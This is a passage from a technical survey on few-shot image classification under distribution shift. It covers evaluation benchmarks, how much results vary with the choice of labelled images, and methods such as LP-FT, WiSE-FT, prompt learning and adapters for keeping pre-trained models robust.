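The episodes have 5, 20 or 50 labelled images per class, according to *SB-MTL* (2020), a study that uses the benchmark. Accuracy tended to fall as the images became less like ordinary photographs. Guo and colleagues also compared plain fine-tuning with meta-learning, which trains a model on many practice episodes so that it adapts quickly to new ones. The practice episodes used ordinary photographs, while the test images included X-rays. The meta-learning methods were 12.8% less accurate on average than fine-tuning, and some did worse than networks with random weights.

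*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combined ten existing datasets into one benchmark, and researchers later added three more. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) describes two standard ways to use it. In one, the model trains on eight of the datasets, including those of birds, fungi and handwritten characters, and the other five are unseen domains. In the other, it trains only on ImageNet, and the remaining 12 datasets, including birds, are all unseen.

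In both benchmarks, the support and query images of an episode come from the same dataset. If the target is X-rays, the classifier learns from a few labelled X-rays and then classifies others from the same collection. The distribution shifts between pre-training and the task, but the query images are in-distribution (ID) relative to the support images. For the wildlife team, the equivalent would be adapting an encoder trained on web photographs to camera-trap pictures, then testing it only at the cameras that supplied the labels.

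### Support-query shift

*Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation* (Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues, 2021) introduces a distribution shift within each episode. The support images come from one domain and the query images from another, with the same classes in both. Neither the classes nor the two domains appear in the training data.

Three datasets test few-shot classifiers when the support and query images come from different distributions. Two apply ImageNet-C-style corruptions to small photographs, so the support images may be noisy, for example, and the query images low in contrast. The third contains handwritten characters and treats each writer as a domain, so a classifier learns five characters from one person's handwriting and has to recognize them in another's.

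Bennequin and colleagues recommend also testing each method without the shift, to measure how much the shift lowers accuracy. Their own method, Transported Prototypes, scored 40.5% on damaged miniImageNet images with one support image per class, and 64.3% when both sets came from the same distribution. On handwriting, it scored 93.6% when the writer changed and 99.7% when the writer didn't. On damaged images from CIFAR-100, which contains tiny photographs in 100 classes, it scored 34.0% with the shift and 85.7% without. The 85.7% looks suspiciously high, because a larger network in another study reached only 71% on undamaged CIFAR-100 images with one image per class.

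The method is transductive, meaning it uses all the query images of an episode together. It moves the class averages towards them before classifying any. A wildlife team that processes a month of photographs at once could use such a method, but a camera that must identify each animal immediately could not. Bennequin and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state whether a method is transductive.

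The episodes are also simpler than real data, because every query image has the same kind of shift. *Dual Adversarial Alignment for Realistic Support-Query Shift Few-shot Learning* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) mixes several kinds within one episode, so the shift varies from image to image. A set of photographs from different phones and cameras, some taken in fog, would have a similar mix.

### Episodes with misleading attributes

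A shift inside an episode can also come from incidental attributes of the images. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) introduced FewSTAB, a program that builds episodes in which relying on such an attribute leads to the wrong class. For example, all the labelled vases might be blue and all the labelled bowls green, while the query set contains a green vase. A classifier that relies on colour will label it a bowl.

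FewSTAB can build such episodes from any existing test set:

1. A captioning model describes every image, and the program keeps the nouns and adjectives as attributes. This gave 1,111 different attributes for miniImageNet's test images.
2. For each of five random classes, the program picks an attribute that some images of the class have and others lack.
3. It fills the support set with images that have their own class's attribute and none of the other four.
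4. It looks for query images that lack their own class's attribute but have one that belongs to another class in the episode.
5. From these candidates, it takes the images with the fewest other common attributes, so that the classifier has few alternative shortcuts.

The score is worst-class accuracy. If $M_c(t)$ is the accuracy on class $c$ in episode $t$, and there are $T$ episodes, the score is

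$$\text{wAcc} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{c} M_c(t)$$

Zheng and colleagues tested ten few-shot methods on miniImageNet, on the larger tieredImageNet, and on CUB-200, a set of 200 bird species. They ran 3,000 episodes per test. Every method did worse on FewSTAB's episodes than on random ones. These are the averages over the ten methods:

| Dataset | Random, 1-shot | FewSTAB, 1-shot | Random, 5-shot | FewSTAB, 5-shot |
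|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 22.3% | 15.1% | 43.9% | 28.8% |
| tieredImageNet | 27.9% | 15.6% | 52.0% | 25.9% |
| CUB-200 | 35.7% | 26.5% | 58.9% | 44.1% |

Accuracy drops more with five support images per class than with one. In a random one-shot episode, the animal's surroundings are already perfectly correlated with its class, as dusk was with the impala photograph, so FewSTAB strengthens the correlation less. Five random images would usually show different surroundings, but FewSTAB chooses five that share the same ones.

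The methods ranked in nearly the same order in random episodes as in FewSTAB's misleading ones. The rank correlation between the two was 0.96 to 1.00 with one support image and 0.90 to 0.95 with five, where 1 means an identical order. Some methods did switch places. On miniImageNet with five support images, for example, ProtoNet was about one point ahead of R2D2, which fits a linear classifier, in random episodes but three points behind it in FewSTAB's.

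Misleading attributes may not account for the whole drop. On miniImageNet, worst-class accuracy fell by 5.1 points when query images were chosen to lack their own class's attribute, and by 13.3 points when they also had to have another class's attribute. This increase is good evidence that the classifiers were misled, but the selected images could also be harder in themselves. Testing the same query images with randomly chosen support images would help to separate the two causes.

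The captioning model also makes mistakes, such as reporting a duck in a picture from a bird class. If "duck" became the misleading attribute, the test would measure whether the classifier recognises other birds after training on duck-like ones. Two captioning models often produced different attributes for CUB-200, but the ten methods ranked almost identically with either model. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of any one drop in accuracy.

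Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MetaCoCo*, collected new images for a similar purpose. They searched for phrases such as "dog on grass" and kept 175,637 images of 100 classes in 155 contexts. An episode's support and query images can share a context or differ in context, and the tested methods did worse when the contexts differed. People checked the images, a step FewSTAB avoids, but the contexts are limited to those in the search phrases.

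### Sixteen images per class

Researchers usually adapt CLIP with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images of every class in a dataset and test it on the full test set, instead of using episodes. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning via Multi-View Collaborative Optimization with Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this. To test robustness, researchers usually train the classifier on 16 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then test it without further training on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

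The classes stay the same, but the test images come from a different distribution than the labelled photographs. The same thing happens when the wildlife team labels its photographs and then adds cameras. The protocol also measures the same classifier's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, so a researcher can calculate its effective robustness. However, CLIP's training data probably already included sketches and renditions like those in the test.

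A set of 16,000 labelled images is large for a "few-shot" test. Giving every class the same number of images is convenient, but *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* criticises this as unrealistic because real collections, like the camera-trap photographs, are rarely balanced.

### How many images is "low-shot"?

Singh and colleagues define low-shot by the total number of images rather than a fixed number per class. The total is roughly 1,000 to 10,000, though their largest sets are bigger. They use the distribution shift that comes with each dataset.

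| Dataset | Smallest set | Largest low-shot set | Images per class, smallest set | Images per class, largest low-shot set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | About 13,000 | 1 | About 13 |
| iWildCam | 1,370 | 25,931 | 1 to 480 | 1 to 9,604 |
| Camelyon17 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 | 15,000 |

One study calls its smallest training set for each dataset "extreme" low-shot. For Camelyon17, that set has 1,500 patches of tumour and 1,500 of normal tissue, which is far too many per class to count as few-shot. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* puts the usual few-shot limit at 10 or 20 images per class.

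The number of weights is another reason the two "extreme" sets pose very different learning problems. With a feature vector of 768 entries, a linear head for Camelyon17's two classes has 1,536 weights, so the 3,000 patches supply about two images per weight. A head for ImageNet with one image per class has 768,000 weights, or 768 weights per image.

The few-shot label is still defensible. The 3,000 patches are only 1% of the training set, and a pathologist has to mark tissue for each class. The patches also come from at most 30 slides at three hospitals, an average of at least 100 per slide. The classifier therefore has only three examples from which to learn how stains vary between hospitals, and more patches from the same hospitals wouldn't change that.

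A study should state the number of images per class, the total number of images, and the number of sources they came from. The number per class can vary within a dataset. In iWildCam, the smallest training set has one image for some species and 480 for the most common class.

### The same method under different tests

The tests place the shift in different positions, so "few-shot robustness" means something different in each.

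| Test | Labelled images | New compared with pre-training | Shift between labelled and test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary episodes | Usually 5 to 25 | Classes | None |
| Cross-domain episodes (Guo and colleagues) | 25 to 250 | Classes and kind of image | None |
| Support-query shift | Usually 5 to 25 | Classes and domains | Damage or handwriting |
| FewSTAB | Usually 5 to 25 | Classes | Incidental attributes |
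| 16-shot ImageNet with CLIP | 16,000 | Probably little | Style, selection or difficulty |
| Low-shot subsets | 1,000 to 30,000 | Depends on the dataset | Cameras, hospitals or style |

How well a method does relative to others can change from one test to another, and even between datasets within the same test. Transductive methods usually do better than others in ordinary episodes because they also use information from the query images. One of them, the Transductive Propagation Network, spreads labels from the support images to nearby query images. Under support-query shift on damaged miniImageNet images, it scored 24.1% with one support image per class, compared with 36.4% for ProtoNet. After the shift, the support and query feature vectors no longer overlap, so closeness is no longer a reliable sign that two images share a class. Yet under the same protocol with damaged CIFAR-100 images,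 it beat ProtoNet by four points.

Methods designed for cross-domain tests also lose much of their advantage on other tests. Zhang and colleagues added one such method, ATA, to three classifiers and found that it lowered the accuracy of all three on MetaCoCo by 1.4 to 2.5 points with one support image. Another method, feature-wise transformation, rescales and shifts the features in training to imitate other domains. With five support images, it raised one classifier's accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered another's by 4.8. Guo and colleagues had already found that the gains it had shown on fairly similar kinds of photographs disappeared on their four target datasets.

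The right test depends on how the classifier will be used after labelling. A hospital that labels a few of its own scans and then classifies more scans from the same machine can learn a lot from a cross-domain test. A team that labels photographs from its old cameras and then installs new ones needs a test with a shift between labelled and test images, even if its classifier does well on a cross-domain test such as X-rays.

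### The luck of the draw

With so few labelled images, accuracy depends heavily on which images are chosen. In *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, Fu, Cao and Wu (2022) tested one method on 500 episodes from miniImageNet, each 5-way 1-shot. Mean accuracy was 69.0%, with a 95% interval from 68.1% to 69.9%, but accuracy in single episodes ranged from 37.3% to nearly 100%.

The narrow interval describes the mean, and a user doesn't get the mean. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of accuracy between episodes and $n$ is the number of episodes, the interval extends this far on each side:

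$$\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In these tests, the standard deviation of accuracy between episodes, $\sigma$, is about 10 points. With 600 episodes the confidence interval is ±0.8 points, but for a single episode ($n = 1$) the range is about ±20. Running more episodes can make the interval arbitrarily narrow. Fu and colleagues cite two published methods with intervals of ±0.20 and ±0.79, where the method with the narrower interval varied slightly more between episodes.

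The ±20-point range somewhat overstates the risk to a user with fixed classes. Part of the variation comes from which five classes the program draws, and part from testing on only 75 query images. At 69% accuracy, testing on 75 images produces a standard deviation of about 5.3 points from chance. Removing that part leaves a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, or a range of ±17, which still includes variation from the choice of classes.

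The choice of labelled images alone can greatly change a classifier's accuracy. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* fine-tuned a small DINOv2 encoder on one image per class from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. The 95% range for accuracy on a single draw ran from below 50% to above 80%. The paper calls this a "sampling lottery" and notes that earlier work often used one to three draws and reported no error bars. With three draws and a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the mean is about ±25 points, so a comparison based on three draws can easily rank the wrong method first. Tests with 1,000 classes should vary less, since lucky and unlucky images partly cancel out.

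Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, searched for the support sets that gave the lowest and highest accuracy. They had 400 candidate images for each of five classes. To find the worst sets, they replaced one support image at a time with whichever lowered accuracy most. On CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100, one method averaged 70.8% with one image per class. Its accuracy fell to 5.3% with the worst support sets, far below the 20% expected by chance, and rose to 87.7% with the best. With ten images per class, the worst sets still gave only 22.2%. Most of the harmful images looked like normal examples of their class, so a person choosing what to label might not notice the problem. The results show that such failures can happen, but not that they are likely, because each task has about ten trillion possible one-shot sets and the search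 used the test labels to find the worst.

Even the confidence interval for the mean can be too narrow. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oops, I Sampled it Again* that most tests use the same images in many episodes. The test part of DTD, a dataset of surface textures, has 840 images, so 600 episodes of 100 images each would use every image about 71 times, and the episodes would be far from independent. For a fine-tuned CLIP model, the usual interval was ±0.56 points, but it grew to ±5.60 when Lafargue and colleagues used each image only once. The wider interval accounts for how much the result could change with a new collection of textures, while the narrower one covers only repeats of the test on the same 840 images.

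Comparing methods on the same episodes recovers some precision, because an unlucky support set tends to lower every method's accuracy. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between the accuracies of two methods across episodes. If each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 8.1 points on shared episodes and 14.1 on separate ones. A comparison on shared episodes therefore needs about a third as many episodes for the same precision.

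A report on few-shot robustness should give the mean and standard deviation of results over several draws of labelled images, and state the number of draws. It should also include the worst results. Fu and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst episode, and also report the average of the ten worst. In their comparison, one method was 3.6 points behind another in mean accuracy but 0.3 points ahead in worst-episode accuracy. A single worst result depends partly on luck and tends to get lower as the number of episodes grows, so the average of the worst 5% of draws would be easier to compare between studies.

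When the shift is between the labelled and test images, the researcher should also calculate the drop from ID to OOD accuracy separately for each draw of labelled images. Suppose the wildlife team trains on ten different sets of labelled photographs, and accuracy at the new cameras falls by an average of five points. If the drop is between four and six points every time, the new cameras reduce accuracy by a predictable amount. If it ranges from zero to 20 points, the choice of photographs to label matters as much as the change of cameras.

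## Methods for adapting a model while keeping it robust

How much accuracy the wildlife team loses at its new cameras also depends on how it adapts the pre-trained model. Fine-tuning all the weights usually works well on familiar kinds of images, but it can undo much of the robustness gained in pre-training. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder on ImageNet's photographs. The model's accuracy rose from 68.35% to 81.3% on ImageNet but fell from 77.6% to 65.6% on ImageNet-R, which shows some of the same classes as paintings, cartoons and toys.

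### How fine-tuning can distort features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, trace the loss to the new head. Their argument has four steps:

1. The developer attaches a head whose weights are random or zero, so it doesn't fit the encoder's features.
2. Training adjusts the head and the encoder at the same time to reduce the error on the labelled images.
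3. These updates change how the encoder responds to patterns that occur in the training images. Its response to patterns that never occur there, such as infrared glow in daytime photographs, stays the same.
4. The head ends up fitted to the changed features. On OOD images, part of the feature vector still follows the old pattern, and the head no longer fits it.

A simple example shows the effect. Suppose each picture consists of two numbers, $x_1$ for spots seen in daylight and $x_2$ for spots seen in infrared, and the correct score for "ocelot" is $15x_1 + 15x_2$. The pre-trained encoder outputs one feature, $4x_1 + 4x_2$, and the head multiplies it by a single weight. The training pictures were all taken in daytime, so $x_2$ is zero in all of them.

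| Method | Encoder's feature | Head | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | $4x_1 + 4x_2$ | 3.75 | $15x_1 + 15x_2$ |
| Fine-tuning, head starts at 0 | $5x_1 + 4x_2$ | 3 | $15x_1 + 12x_2$ |

Both classifiers are exactly right on daytime pictures. At night the linear probe is still right, but the fine-tuned model's score is 20% too low. When training uses squared error and very small steps, the square of the head's weight minus the square of the encoder's weight on $x_1$ stays constant. The fine-tuned weights, 3 for the head and 5 for the encoder, follow from this rule, since the difference starts at 0 − 16 = −16 and ends at 9 − 25 = −16.

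The harm comes from how far the head has to move, because the encoder changes along with it. A common explanation is that a random head sends large, arbitrary updates into the encoder. That may happen in practice, but the harm can occur without it. In the example, the head starts at zero, so the encoder's first update is zero, and every later step is tiny.

Kumar and colleagues prove the general result for a two-layer linear network. They assume that the pre-trained features are close to ideal for both ID and OOD images, and that the OOD images contain patterns missing from the training images. As the features approach the ideal, the linear probe's OOD error becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning, however early the fine-tuning stops. Fine-tuning does better on ID images because it can correct small flaws in the features, which a linear probe can't do.

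Kumar and colleagues point out that when there are very few labelled images to train on, even ID images will contain patterns that the training images don't cover. They cite earlier work in which linear probes could beat fine-tuning on ID images with so few examples. With more than about 30 images per class, fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets in that work.

### Training the head first

LP-FT, short for "linear probing, then fine-tuning", fits the head before changing the encoder, so that fine-tuning doesn't start with a badly fitting head. In the small example, linear probing gives a head of 3.75 and the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Real features aren't ideal, so fine-tuning still improves them, but the head needs to change much less.

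Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten shifts, with training sets of about 20,000 to more than a million images.

| Test | Plain fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID average | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| OOD average | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| DomainNet (trained on sketches, tested on other styles) | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Living17 (new subtypes) | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
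| CIFAR-10.1 (a close copy of CIFAR-10's test set) | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

The linear probe's average OOD lead of 6.9 points over plain fine-tuning comes mostly from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where it was 18 to 24 points ahead. On the other seven datasets it led by an average of 1.2 points. As the theory predicts, it lost on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, whose creators had tried to avoid any shift. It also lost on Living17 when Kumar and colleagues used an older encoder with poorer features, scoring 66% to fine-tuning's 71%.

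Fine-tuning was still less accurate than linear probing on OOD data when it was stopped early. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using OOD test accuracy, which wouldn't be available in practice, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. On Living17, fine-tuning moved the feature vectors of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. In the linear theory, the encoder's response to patterns the training data doesn't cover stays the same, but the OOD features moved almost 90% as far as the ID ones. LP-FT moved both groups less than a fifteenth as far. Its advantage may therefore come from changing the encoder very little, whether or not fine-tuning causes a mismatch between the head and the features.

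Starting from a good head evidently isn't enough to stop fine-tuning from reducing accuracy under distribution shift. CLIP's head, built from class names, already fits its features reasonably well. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, started from that head and fine-tuned all the weights of a large CLIP model on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy over five shifted datasets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

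### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues' remedy, WiSE-FT, leaves the fine-tuning as it is and then moves every weight part of the way back to its pre-trained value:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the weights of the zero-shot model, $\theta_1$ are the fine-tuned weights, and $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1. If a weight was 0.40 before fine-tuning and 0.60 after it, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.50 and $\alpha = 0.25$ gives 0.45. The result is a single model that runs as fast as the original, and trying another $\alpha$ requires no further training.

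Averaging the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning can produce a model that is better than both. The reason is easiest to see when fine-tuning has changed only the head, because averaging the weights then gives the same result as averaging the class scores. In the example below, the scores are invented and both pictures show a violin.

| Picture | Zero-shot scores (violin, cello) | Fine-tuned scores | Average |
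|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 4, 5 | 9, 4 | 6.5, 4.5 |
| Drawing | 8, 4 | 4, 5 | 6, 4.5 |

If a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version each narrowly misclassify a different image, and the other model gets that image right by a wider margin, their average classifies both correctly. Wortsman and colleagues found that, with linear heads, the zero-shot model had a wider margin between its top two scores on shifted images, while the fine-tuned model had a wider margin on ImageNet.

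Weight averaging has no such simple explanation when fine-tuning has changed the whole network. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts gives roughly chance accuracy. But here the two networks share a starting point, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues observed this but say the exact shape of the error along such lines is an open problem.

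| CLIP model (ViT-L/14) | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned head only | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned head only, averaged with $\alpha = 0.5$ | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights fine-tuned, averaged with $\alpha = 0.5$ | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift. They also report results for an "optimal" $\alpha$, chosen separately for each column using the test results. It raised the average on the shifted sets only from 76.9% to 77.4%, so the default is nearly as good here.

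WiSE-FT also makes the choice of training settings less risky. In one comparison, a tenfold change in learning rate changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.3 points but changed accuracy on the shifted sets by as much as 8 points. A developer couldn't have chosen the better learning rate from ImageNet accuracy alone. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot weights recovered most of the accuracy on the shifted sets that the higher learning rate had lost.

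The default $\alpha$ doesn't suit every fine-tuning method. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) introduces one for which a mid-range $\alpha$ was not close to optimal, probably because the fine-tuned weights leave the low-error region that the pre-trained model shares with most ordinarily fine-tuned models.

Models such as MSN have no text encoder, and therefore no zero-shot head for the starting model $\theta_0$. Singh and colleagues instead used a linear probe as the starting model and kept $\alpha$ at 0.5. Using a linear probe requires fitting the head on the same few images used for fine-tuning.

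### A newer comparison, and averages of several models

Chopra and colleagues report how much robustness WiSE-FT recovers with the smaller ViT-B/16 encoder. The table also includes TPGM, which keeps the weights close to their pre-trained values during training rather than moving them back afterwards, as WiSE-FT does.

| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.35% | 61.9% | 48.3% | 77.6% | 50.1% |
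| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3% | 70.6% | 45.1% | 65.6% | 36.6% |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5% | 73.1% | 51.6% | 75.1% | 47.6% |
| TPGM | 82.85% | 73.5% | 50.2% | 72.8% | 48.5% |

WiSE-FT regains 9.5 of the 12 points that plain fine-tuning lost on ImageNet-R, and it is slightly better than plain fine-tuning on ImageNet. It is still 2.5 points below zero-shot CLIP on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, so a team that cares only about renditions would do best not to fine-tune.

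WiSE-FT looks much weaker with the coarser ViT-B/32 encoder. It scored 70.2% on ImageNet, compared with 74.9% for plain fine-tuning, and both methods averaged about 56% across ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. A low $\alpha$ could explain the ImageNet result. Chopra and colleagues measured how far each method moved the weights, relative to their original size, and found 0.38 for plain fine-tuning and 0.08 for WiSE-FT. WiSE-FT's distance is proportional to $\alpha$, so if both figures come from the same fine-tuned model, $\alpha$ was about 0.2.

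But a WiSE-FT model that close to zero-shot CLIP should have kept more of its accuracy on ImageNet-R, where zero-shot CLIP scored 68.8% and the fine-tuned model 60.9%. Choosing between those two models at random for each image, in the proportions set by $\alpha$, would give about 67%, yet WiSE-FT scored 63.8%. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging the weights always did at least as well as such a random mixture on their ImageNet sets. Something other than $\alpha$ must have differed, so the ViT-B/32 result is weak evidence against the method.

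*Model soups* (2022) extends weight averaging to several fine-tuned models. Developers often fine-tune the same pre-trained model many times with different settings, keep the version that does best on validation images and discard the rest. A model soup averages their weights instead:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i$$

A model soup averages the weights of models fine-tuned in separate runs, so a weight that ends at 0.60, 0.52 and 0.44 in three runs becomes 0.52. The averaged model is often better than the best single one and takes no more compute to run. A "greedy" soup adds models one at a time and keeps each one only if accuracy on validation images doesn't fall, so it needs labelled images that a few-shot team may not be able to spare.

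A model soup, which averages the weights from several fine-tuning runs, can reduce errors specific to individual runs, but it can't correct an error they all share. For example, if every run trains on the same photograph of an impala at dusk, every run may link impalas with dusk, and then the averaged model will too. WiSE-FT has a better chance of weakening that link because it mixes in the model's weights from before it was fine-tuned on the photograph.

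### Learned prompts

Another approach freezes CLIP's encoders and trains only a small number of extra values. CLIP's text encoder first turns each word of a prompt such as "a photo of a margay" into a vector. **CoOp**, the prompt-learning method from the earlier wildlife tests, replaces the vectors for "a photo of a" with trainable vectors and keeps the class name. With 16 trainable vectors of 512 entries each, shared by all classes, it trains 8,192 numbers, compared with about 86 million in a ViT-B/16. Each row of the new head must be the text encoder's output for some prompt, which makes it harder for the model to memorise incidental details of the training images.

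The learned prompt is the same for every image, and it can overfit the training classes. **CoCoOp** adds a small network that adjusts the prompt to each image, so a drawing can get a different prompt from a photograph. This is slower, because the text encoder has to process the class names again for every image. **MaPLe** also learns prompt vectors for the image encoder, at several layers, and links them to the text encoder's vectors.

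CoOp's prompts also transfer poorly to other sets of classes. *GRPO-TTA* (Li, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) lists results on ten other datasets, including ones of aircraft, flowers, textures and satellite images. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 64.59%, CoOp 63.88% and CoCoOp 64.63%. On satellite images, CoOp scored four points lower than CLIP with hand-written prompts. A wildlife team that later adds a species to its list should therefore check whether the learned prompt still works for it.

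### Adapters

Adapters are small additions that work on or inside a frozen model. **Tip-Adapter** keeps the zero-shot classifier and adds a memory of the labelled images. It stores each labelled image's feature vector with its label, and it classifies a new image in three steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity $s_j$ between the new image and each stored image $j$.
2. It turns each similarity into a vote for that image's class, with a strength of $\exp(-\kappa(1-s_j))$. The constant $\kappa$ controls how quickly votes weaken as similarity falls.
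3. It adds up the votes for each class, multiplies them by a constant $\eta$, and adds them to the zero-shot scores.

In an invented example, the memory holds one ocelot and one margay, $\kappa$ is 5 and $\eta$ is 0.5. The picture shows an ocelot, but the zero-shot scores favour "margay" by 0.30 to 0.28.

| | Similarity to stored ocelot, margay | Votes | Final scores (ocelot, margay) |
|---|---|---|---|
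| Picture from an old camera | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.61, 0.22 | 0.58, 0.41 |
| Picture from a new camera | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.08, 0.06 | 0.32, 0.33 |

At the old camera, the memory corrects the mistake. The picture from the new camera doesn't look much like either stored image, so both votes are weak and the zero-shot answer doesn't change. But the memory can do harm if the new picture resembles a stored one for the wrong reason. For example, if both cameras point at a fallen log and the stored picture of the log shows a margay, the margay gets a strong vote.

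Tip-Adapter can work without any training, and Tip-Adapter-F adds a short round of it. *Training-Only Heterogeneous Image-Patch-Text Graph Supervision for Advancing Few-Shot Learning Adapters* (Mohammad, Behera and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tip-Adapter-F raises ImageNet accuracy from 60.3% to 61.1% with one image per class and to 65.5% with 16. The paper also introduces TOGA, which trains the adapter with help from a larger network that processes separate patches of each image. Because TOGA discards the larger network after training, it runs exactly like Tip-Adapter-F.

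TOGA scores 72.3% on ImageNet, almost seven points above Tip-Adapter-F. The two probably use different encoders, since zero-shot CLIP scores 60.3% in the table that compares them and 66.7% in the paper's robustness table. A better encoder would account for much of TOGA's lead.

### Reading the 16-shot results

Mohammad and colleagues' robustness table covers ImageNet and four shifted sets. The table omits the number of labelled images, but TOGA's ImageNet score matches their reported score for 16 images per class. The last column below is the average score on the four shifted sets. KgCoOp and ProGrad are versions of CoOp that keep what they learn closer to CLIP's original knowledge.

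| Method | ImageNet | R | A | V2 | Sketch | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.7% | 74.0% | 47.8% | 60.8% | 46.2% | 57.2% |
| CoOp | 71.5% | 75.2% | 49.7% | 64.2% | 48.0% | 59.3% |
| CoCoOp | 71.0% | 76.2% | 50.6% | 64.1% | 48.8% | 59.9% |
| MaPLe | 70.7% | 77.0% | 50.9% | 64.1% | 49.2% | 60.3% |
| KgCoOp | 71.2% | 76.7% | 50.7% | 64.1% | 49.0% | 60.1% |
| ProGrad | 72.2% | 74.6% | 49.4% | 64.7% | 47.6% | 59.1% |
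| TOGA | 72.3% | 77.4% | 49.8% | 65.9% | 49.9% | 60.8% |

Every method beats zero-shot CLIP on every test set. Adapting the models to 16,000 photographs did not make them worse at classifying drawings, whereas full fine-tuning on all of ImageNet lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 12 points.

CoOp gains 4.8 points over zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but only 2.1 on average on the shifted sets, which is its relative robustness as defined earlier. Its effective robustness has probably fallen, because on the curve that Singh and colleagues fitted, a rise from 66.7% to 71.5% on ImageNet corresponds to a gain of about 3.7 points on the shifted sets. This comparison is rough because their average also includes ObjectNet. CoOp's largest gain is 3.4 points on ImageNet-V2, the shifted set closest to the training photographs, and its average gain on the other three is 1.6 points.

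The gaps between the methods are much harder to interpret. CoCoOp, KgCoOp and MaPLe are within 0.4 points of one another on the shifted average. ImageNet-A has only 7,500 images, so a single accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points either way. Comparing methods on the same images narrows that margin, but the choice of labelled training images adds uncertainty, and the table gives no standard deviations. The table also misprints CoOp's five-set average as 61.1%, when its five scores average 61.7%, an error larger than many of the differences between methods.

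Among the prompt methods, ProGrad has the highest accuracy on ImageNet and the lowest on the shifted datasets, while MaPLe shows the reverse. MaPLe may be more robust by design. The pattern could also arise because some methods trained for longer, as effective robustness tends to fade during training.

The comparison with full fine-tuning changes the amount of data along with the method, so it does not establish that training few weights protects robustness. LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable ones, is a counterexample. For a 768 by 768 matrix and thin matrices with 64 columns or rows, LoRA trains 98,304 numbers instead of 589,824. Chopra and colleagues used LoRA to train CLIP on ImageNet with a ViT-B/32 encoder. On their combined average over shifted sets and other classification tasks, LoRA scored 55.0%, plain fine-tuning 56.6% and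 zero-shot CLIP 57.4%. Partial fine-tuning, which trains only some of the encoder's layers, is another way to limit the change.

### Labelled examples in the prompt

A multimodal language model, which accepts both pictures and text, can use labelled images without any training. The user puts them into the prompt with their labels, followed by the new picture and a list of possible answers. This is in-context learning. *Instruction Distillation* (2026) defines the prediction as the class that the frozen model finds most probable given the prompt:

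$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\; p(c \mid e_1, \dots, e_K, x)$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_K$ are the labelled examples and $x$ is the new picture. No weights change, so fine-tuning can't distort the features, but the examples can still cause wrong predictions.

In early tests from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4V and similar models given no examples often beat fine-tuned classifiers on natural images but struggled with medical images. In *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) then tried adding examples. They tested Google's Gemini on Camelyon17 tissue patches from each hospital in turn, giving it examples from the other hospitals.

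| Examples in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| One, chosen at random | 53.9% |
| One, the most similar according to CLIP | 59.9% |
| One, chosen by a purpose-built selector | 62.8% |

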